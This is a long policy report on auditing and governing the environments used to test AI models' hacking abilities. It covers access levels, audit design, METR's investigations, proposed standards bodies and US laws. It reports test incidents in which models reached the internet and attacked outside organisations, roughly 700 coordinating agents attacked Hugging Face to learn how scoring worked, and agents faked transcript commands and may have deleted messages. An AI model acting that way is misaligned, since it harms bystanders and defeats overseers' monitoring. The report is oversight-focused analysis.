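| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities of different words | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: inspect the model's internals fully and train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test result |

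Giving evaluators more access makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also increases the risk that someone will steal the model or leak trade secrets, and takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms.

These standards treat time as a separate part of access. Some evaluators have had less than a week of access before a release, while others have had more than 20 working days. Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours is near the short end.

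Access arrangements don't always fit a single level. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could send the model requests and read its reasoning for ten working days, which is black-box access. But Anthropic also provided much more than minimal information: it gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for an interview. A single label would hide this difference, so evaluators would do better to report model access, information and time separately.

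The levels also don't cover what an evaluator may publish. METR saw confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. An evaluator with excellent access may therefore produce a report that outsiders can barely check. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter addresses this by asking developers to limit redactions to a fixed period and a short list of reasons, such as security and privacy.

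#### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Developers often cite security when they restrict access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make that concern specific enough to act on. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts.

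The paper's matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each of seven risks under each of six types of access, which range from sending a model requests to using the developer's computing infrastructure. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The paper also proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

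A developer worried about theft could use the matrix to protect the model's internals while allowing extensive requests, instead of refusing all access. The ratings are expert opinions, not measured rates of theft or leaks. The paper excludes testing by government regulators and models that anyone can download, so it would not cover a case like Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3. RUSI offers the matrix as a starting point for shared rules, and neither developers nor evaluators have to follow it.

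### Rules for the environment itself

Almost all of these documents deal with the quality of the evidence or the developer's secrets. The incidents of 2026 harmed people outside the test, and very few rules were written with such people in mind.

| Document | Main concern | Closest it comes to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, third-party assessments | Useful outside assessments | Lists secure testing environments as future work |
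| Frontier Model Forum, cyber risks | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Describes capture-the-flag environments as isolated |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Clear reporting | Asks which safeguards were active |
| AEF-1 | Independent evaluators | Its terms on control, conflicts and access do not address it |
| Access levels (Charnock and colleagues) | Rigorous tests without leaks | Protections against misuse by evaluators |
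| RUSI matrix (Hurel and colleagues) | Secure access for outsiders | Lists stolen credentials among its risks |
| *Securing AI testing environments* | Safe testing of hacking ability | Covers it directly |

The Frontier Model Forum identified the gap in August 2025, nearly a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Its February 2026 report described capture-the-flag exercises as taking place in strictly controlled environments. That was the intention, but the earliest of Anthropic's incidents had happened the month before. Testers still needed to be checked to see whether they followed the good practice the report described.

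The access documents mostly treat the evaluator as the possible threat. Charnock and colleagues consider a malicious evaluator who uses an unrestricted model to attack someone, and RUSI's seven risks concern the developer's model and systems. Neither covers what happened in 2026, when a model attacked strangers while an honest evaluator was following the agreed procedure.

An evaluator's level of access is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a test is for the public. A black-box evaluator may test a model with its classifiers switched off and an open internet connection. An evaluator with white-box access who studies the model's internals on an offline computer may pose almost no danger to the public, even though a leak would harm the developer far more.

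The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, is the clearest exception. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise hacking tests, and it recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. But it is voluntary, like the American agencies' practices, so a developer can choose which parts to follow.

The case for flexible measurement is much weaker for containment. Developers may need different exercises, and some exercises may need different connections, but any tester can check that a model reaches only the addresses it is meant to. Reports could state which connections were open, who tested them, when, and what they found. Reporting on active safeguards is already part of STREAM, so this would be a small addition. Readers would still need some assurance that the check had taken place.

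## How an independent audit would work

An audit would give outsiders more than a company's word that its hacking tests are closed off from the internet. No complete audit of this kind seems to be public. The closest examples are METR's investigations of the 2026 incidents, which focus on the models' behaviour. Auditors can still build a workable procedure from steps used in financial auditing and security testing.

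### From the claim to the published statement

The auditor first needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "Our tests are secure" is too vague to check. Suppose an evaluator has 400 hacking exercises and claims that, from January to June, no machine in any of them could contact an address outside the exercise's permitted list. An auditor can check this claim, and both sides know in advance what would disprove it.

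The auditor then requests evidence. No single kind is enough.

| Evidence | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network configuration and its history | Which connections the rules allowed, and when | The rules may not cover every machine |
| Contracts and setup documents | Who had to close and check each connection | Both parties may share a wrong assumption |
| Prompts | What the testers told the model about the network and the scope | The network may not match the description |
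| Network logs | Which outside addresses the machines contacted | An open connection that nobody used leaves no trace |
| Transcripts | What the model tried, and the reasons it gave | The model may have misread its situation or altered the record |

An auditor who compared the prompts with the network could have found the fault behind Anthropic's incidents without reading any transcripts.

The auditor also tests the environment directly, by trying to reach the internet from every machine and triggering the emergency stop.

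Testing only a sample of the exercises could miss some with an open connection, and even one of those can harm a stranger. If 5% of the exercises were open, a random sample of 60 would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of including none of them. An auditor who found no open exercises in the sample could therefore be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 20 of the 400 were open. Connection tests take little effort, so software could test all 400 exercises, and the auditor could sample only the transcripts. The tests would still show only which connections were open on the day of testing. For January to June, the auditor would depend on the configuration history and the logs.

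Suppose the tests show that a model could reach GitHub in two exercises, and the logs for February are missing. The auditor would find the claim false for those two exercises, unproven for February and supported for the rest. Financial auditors make a similar distinction when they decline to give an opinion because they lack evidence. If missing logs counted as a pass, evaluators would benefit from keeping poor records.

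The evaluator would have to close the two connections, search its records for any model that had used them, and tell anyone affected. It would also have to work out why its own checks had missed GitHub, because other exercises may share the same template. The auditor would then repeat the failed tests.

The published statement would give the claim, the period, the tests, the result and anything the auditor could not check. It would also disclose who paid and what the evaluator removed before publication. It could leave out addresses and flaws that would help an attacker.

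### How long a result stays valid

An audit can examine how an organisation designed its controls or how well they worked over time. SOC 2, a common security audit for companies that handle other people's data, comes in both forms. A Type I audit assesses the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type II audit also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. METR has a Type I certification for its own security.

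A design audit that relied on documents could easily have passed Irregular's exercises, because both companies believed the connection was closed. An audit of operation at OpenAI from May to early July would have had much more evidence to draw on, including the notes that models left each other and the June 27 alert.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's accurate conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and use software to check fast-changing systems continuously.

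In a testing environment, software could repeat the connection test before every run and send the result to the auditor. The finding would lapse if someone changed the network rules or if the testers began testing a much stronger model, since the open internet access that AISI had accepted with earlier models proved dangerous with Mythos 5.

Continuous checks find only the problems they are programmed to look for, so they would probably have missed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server. The auditor's live connection would also add another possible way out of the sandbox. Standards can go out of date too, and an auditor who checked an environment against an old one would be certifying outdated practice. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that even a tester who followed every best practice would probably need new ones.

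### Four levels of assurance

Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Some of these organisations could gain work if auditing became common, but the paper is the most detailed public plan for it. It appeared in January 2026, months before the first disclosures.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They want the audit to cover the whole organisation, because a badly run company can still have a sound model or system. They also point out that a model can cause harm without reaching customers, as OpenAI's research prototype did six months later.

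The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The last column applies them to testing environments.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Rough meaning for a claim about containment |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The exercises examined look closed, if the company described them accurately |
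| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of the company | The company's testing as a whole looks well contained |
| AAL-3 | Fewer remaining assumptions; not yet feasible | Little of the conclusion depends on trusting the company |
| AAL-4 | Rules out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | The company has not hidden an important open connection |

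An AAL-1 auditor might test the 400 exercises on the hypothetical evaluator's list. An AAL-2 auditor would also interview staff and check the list against contracts and computing records for missing exercises. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out a 401st exercise that the evaluator had deliberately concealed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. No audit available today can rule out deception by a determined company. But nobody appears to have hidden the open connections of 2026, so an AAL-1 audit with a connection test could have found them.

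### What METR could check at OpenAI

METR's August 2026 investigation is the best public example of outsiders examining a test that went wrong. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

The agreement set seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions or worked together. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned remedies, the subjects an audit of the testing environment would start with. It also excluded the models' earlier behaviour in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI used CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its account of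 what the models did on its network, but the only outside report it promised the public was the one from METR and Redwood.

The investigation changed the public account of why the models attacked Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI had said that they were trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, since they could already produce the secret data for any of their tasks. Better protection for the solutions would not have removed that reason to attack. METR also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

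An auditor could check whether an evaluator had handed over a complete set of records by trying to trace a random sample of activity back to them. METR did this with transcripts from OpenAI. It first had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and a selection like that can leave out agents that behaved differently. After METR noted the limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

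METR could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. METR also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure and could only ask for data. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. They looked for ways to falsify their transcripts to mislead the scorer, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked command. METR found only small, obvious trial fakes, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system running it, so METR also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages.

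METR also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that METR did not catch for some time. METR acknowledges that it often had to defer to the model's work. Having another developer's model read the transcripts as well would reduce the risk that problems are missed because the investigating model and the model under investigation have the same weaknesses.

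*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, explains that METR did not mean to claim it had audited anything. The August investigation was not an audit in the strict sense either, because it did not check a stated claim or compare OpenAI's practices with a standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed a full investigation that would go further. Investigators would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

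### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, and covers all four incidents in Irregular's environments. In July, Anthropic was also discussing letting METR run the models involved.

The review appears to be unfinished. Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had signed the agreement, which lasts eight weeks unless both sides extend it. Counted from that date, it would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. So far, then, only Anthropic has concluded from this review that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

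Gathering transcripts for the review has already led Anthropic to the fourth incident. Preparing for an outside review can make a company examine records it would otherwise have left alone.

METR's other published reviews of Anthropic concern its risk reports and its use of AI in research, not the hacking tests. Their terms can vary considerably within a few weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

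For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A published disagreement like this is some evidence that the reviewer can act independently of the company it reviews.

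Anthropic told METR that it had heavily redacted a companion assessment because the information could help other developers advance faster. This problem should arise less often in audits of containment, because an auditor can report an open connection without revealing anything about how the company trains its models.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In these arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see, and often pays it. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes the report can quietly hire someone else next time.

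METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for such assessments. It does not need fees because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during the investigation, and it still depends on invitations. METR acknowledged that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future and that this influenced how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

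A commenter on the version METR posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with a law requiring it if companies refuse. Such a law would address investigators' dependence on invitations better than any voluntary agreement could.

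An evaluator may also have built the part of the evaluation that failed. Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular, which made sense because Irregular knew the environments. But an independent audit would have needed someone from outside both companies, because Irregular had built the environments and Anthropic had written the prompts.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026, sets out five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. METR's investigation at OpenAI had ended by then, but it makes a useful test case.

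| Condition in the letter | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and receive no reward that depends on their findings | No payment, but free use of models; OpenAI could redact confidential information |
| Companies use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish disagreements | One team of three studied the models' behaviour |
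| Methods, findings and terms are public, with redactions limited in time and to specific reasons | Terms and methods were public; OpenAI limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty |
| Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including secure funding | METR had its own funding but was concerned about discouraging future invitations |
| Access matches that of senior employees who do similar work | No direct access to infrastructure; the main model was closed to everyone |

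The first condition still allows a fixed fee, so a company could drop an evaluator after a critical report. The fourth condition, secure funding, is meant to prevent this but doesn't specify who would provide the money.

The letter is also stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. It names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025. Accenture could therefore meet Anthropic's criteria but not the letter's.

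An evaluator could meet all five conditions and still produce little that outsiders can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence, and companies' promises to let evaluators in leave open how to make the results useful. METR, for example, had access from the first day, but it could not tell how representative its first set of transcripts was until OpenAI supplied a fuller set and METR tested it.

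*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a deeper objection. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This objection is strong for audits of a model's intentions but much weaker for audits of containment, because an auditor can test whether a machine can reach GitHub by trying to connect. Containment is therefore a sensible place for AI auditing to begin.

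### Lessons from laboratories and accountants

Laboratories that test food, blood or building materials can be accredited. An accreditation body sends experts to watch the staff work and examine their equipment and records, and it repeats these visits at intervals. Many laboratories also take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends them all identical samples and compares their results.

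An accreditation body could test AI evaluators by giving each one a copy of a test environment with ten planted faults, such as a blocked internet connection that still lets GitHub through, and counting how many it finds. This would measure competence better than reviewing paperwork. The body would have to keep inventing new faults, since evaluators would learn the old ones. Accreditation would not make an evaluator independent, however. Manufacturers can pay accredited laboratories to test their products, which can give even a competent laboratory a reason to please its customer.

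An evaluator that sold exercises to a developer and also audited the developer's testing would have a conflict of interest similar to Arthur Andersen's when it audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts and losses. Enron corrected several years of accounts in late 2001 and went bankrupt within weeks, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

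In response, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence than a single failure of how much the payment arrangement matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors randomly assigned to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the payment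 method alone.

AI developers could copy this arrangement by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors at random and has some of the auditors' tests repeated, but random assignment would need more than a handful of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose milder measures, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

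### Who would audit the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. An "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB would oversee it. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For hacking tests, it could repeat the connection tests on a sample of exercises that an auditor had already passed. It would not have to repeat every audit, because auditors who expect occasional checks have a reason to be careful.

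METR would need this kind of oversight too. In 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. Its SOC 2 certification provides an outside check, but SOC 2 audits mainly cover how an organisation protects its systems and data. They would not normally establish whether a model in one of METR's tests could attack someone outside the test.

Government institutes are harder to oversee, because they may hold classified material and few outsiders have the expertise. AISI investigated its own July incident, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped it improve its controls, is also part of the British state. Anthropic plans to analyse the transcripts, but it built the model responsible for most of the unauthorised actions, so it has an interest in how much blame falls on AISI's instructions. Anthropic's signed agreement with METR covers only the four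 incidents in Irregular's environments.

AISI and another country's institute could review each other's environments, as accreditation bodies already assess one another. Foreign reviewers would understand the tests, but they could not see everything and might go easy on a partner that will soon be inspecting them. Britain's National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament on public spending, has less technical knowledge but no such reason to be lenient. It could hire specialists to check whether AISI had made the changes that the foreign reviewers recommended.

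## Who could set and enforce a shared practice

A developer can voluntarily adopt good testing rules and hire an auditor, but getting every developer to do so takes someone with power over the reluctant ones. By the end of 2026, the companies, the White House, several states, the European Union and the courts had all played some part in this.

These routes differ in who writes the rules, whether the rules cover tests before a model's release, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Coverage before release matters because most product rules begin to apply when a company offers something to customers. The incidents of 2026 all happened during tests, and one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that began at release would not have covered them.

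Contracts already help set and enforce a shared practice. The commitments that Anthropic requested from its outside testers in August 2026 apply before release, and a tester that broke them would presumably lose access to Anthropic's models. But Anthropic wrote those rules and decides whether to enforce them, and they give outsiders no power over Anthropic itself.

### A standards body run by the developers

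In mid-September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He had proposed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States.

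FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members, but the law generally requires firms that trade securities for the American public to join. FINRA writes detailed rules, sends examiners to its members' offices, and can fine, suspend or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

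This model is attractive for hacking tests because people who build sandboxes for a living could write the rules and revise them faster than a legislature could, while a public agency could still reject rules that were too lenient. It could also cover tests run before release, since FINRA's authority extends to how a member runs its business and not only what it sells.

The three companies have since planned a version without the public agency, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, it does not appear to have launched.

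*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

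SAFA's planned work covers much of what a shared practice for hacking tests would need. It would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it should also run tests. Some members of the working group think CAISI, the US government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models, but they have not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

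The plan is weakest on enforcement. Nobody has said publicly what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, whereas a developer that left SAFA could go on training and selling models as before. Leaving would lose a developer business if large customers or insurers insisted on membership, but that pressure would take time to build and would work best on companies that sell to cautious customers.

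The founders would also have trouble finding people with no stake in the outcome. 李 names Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, as possible science advisers, though the working group had not approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject well, but Barnes could end up advising a body that accredits METR, and Christiano one that oversees OpenAI.

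Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, particularly those that publish their models for anyone to download. This is a fair concern about any body that three leading companies design for themselves. It applies more to testing abilities than to containment, because a small developer can check its network connections cheaply but may struggle to pay for months of outside evaluation.

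#### Meta's objection

Meta is not one of SAFA's founders, and the working group did not expect to include it in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could still apply to Meta later if its models reached a set level of ability.

Zuckerberg has actively opposed the project. He reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). On September 15 he argued that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act on safety on its own (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026). He later told an interviewer, "I don't think that we need some kind of industry-wide coordination". In his view, each developer should take the time it needs when it sees a problem (Yildirim, *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety*, 2026).

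This argument works when a developer can see a problem and would bear the consequences, but neither condition held reliably in 2026. Anthropic did not notice the open connections for months, and the organisations whose systems its models entered had no business connection to the test. Meta's incident began in an environment supplied by an evaluator that two of its rivals were also using, so each company's own precautions did little to protect it from the shared fault.

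### Certification like that of aircraft

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed certifying AI models the way aircraft are certified. In September 2026 he also called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. They had already begun discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in stages. A manufacturer must first show, through analysis, ground tests and flights, that a design meets the FAA's safety rules. It then needs approval for its production methods, and every finished aircraft needs its own certificate. Significant changes to the design need new approval. The FAA can also ground aircraft it has already certified.

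In Hassabis's model, the industry writes the rules under a public agency's supervision. Under aircraft-style certification, the agency writes the rules itself and decides whether each product may enter service. This gives the agency far more power over a reluctant developer, but a legislature would have to create the agency, and it would need enough experts to use that power well.

Aviation rules also cover test flights. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before it flies, and test pilots must generally fly it over open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic. These rules serve the same purpose as a sandbox. A certification system for AI could likewise require approval of the testing environment before anyone runs a dangerous model in it. Certifying only the finished product would not have covered any of the incidents of 2026.

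The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and it grounded the aircraft only in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. An AI agency would similarly be tempted to rely on developers' employees, because they include many of the people who understand the newest models. Aviation regulators can also draw on decades of agreed measurements, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to measure hacking ability.

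### The White House accord

The broadest agreement so far came from the White House. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

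| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work |
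| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of them and see that someone fixes the problems they find |

The passage about hacking is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. It also resolves the question about release reasonably well. The accord mentions only "training and deployment", and a hacking test before release is strictly neither. But the promise that models will not hack outside systems has no obvious exception for tests. To keep it, a company would have to control its testing environments, including those it gets from outside firms.

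It is less clear what controls would be required. Each company designs its own, so six auditors could examine six different sets of rules and all report success. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, which could narrow the differences over time.

This probably explains why Zuckerberg could sign the accord within a week of rejecting coordination. At the White House he supported several layers of auditing and controls and spoke in favour of building public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He appears to object to rules that competitors write together, not to outside auditors. Meta may therefore accept a requirement that each developer commission an audit more readily than a common standard for auditors to apply.

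#### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published a timetable, summarised in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The White House says the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which the accord named. Elon Musk runs both.

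All these commitments are voluntary, and none of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and meet the timetable even if the auditor did not report for years. The White House also did not require the results to be published.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards. An auditor could use that month to learn how a company works. It might even help improve the draft standards, but then it would later be checking its own advice.

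#### Consequences of breaking the accord

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to its text, the measures might one day become law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

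Older laws could still make the promises partly enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A developer that advertised independent audits but did not hold them could face the same treatment. Companies with public shareholders, which have included Anthropic since November, also face legal action if they mislead investors. But these laws punish false statements, so a company that made modest promises and kept them would have little to fear, even if its testing environments were poor.

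#### Voluntary testing under the June order

The administration already had another voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2, 2026 lets developers submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The White House reviewed this framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4, while the testing incidents were still coming to light.

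Under this arrangement, government testers would examine models before release, but they would learn how well a model can hack, not whether the developer's own sandboxes are closed. The 30-day window also opens too late to catch problems that start in training, as OpenAI's did, and it would not cover prototypes that the developer never plans to release. Government testers can also have accidents, as AISI did, so their environments would need the same checks.

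### American state laws

Three US states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Each large developer has to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It also has to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

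New York has a similar law with a shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in that amount in about ten minutes, so it would probably worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

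Illinois goes further on checking, with a law that its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors time to train staff and agree on methods. But AI models' hacking ability can change greatly in that time, as the results on AISI's expert-level exercises showed.

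None of these laws contains a detailed standard for testing environments. In California, the developer largely writes its own rules and the state enforces them. If Anthropic promised in its framework that every hacking test would run without internet access, an open connection could be a violation even if no model used it, so a cautious legal department might promise less.

The laws also place their duties on developers. An independent evaluator that trains no large models, such as Irregular, falls outside California's definition of a developer, so the state would have to regulate its environments through the developers that hire it.

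#### Whether the laws would have covered the 2026 incidents

One objection to these laws is that they would not have covered the incidents that prompted the debate. For California's reporting duty, this is largely right. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Application to the 2026 cases |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No known case |
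| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known case came close |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Developers lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly the attack on Hugging Face |

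The last kind excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. But OpenAI's test was designed to measure skill at exploiting software flaws, and its agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts while coordinating on an unauthorised message board. That looks like an attempt to evade monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted to fool the scoring, not its security staff, and that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A court might accept either argument or reject both, so the law could apply.

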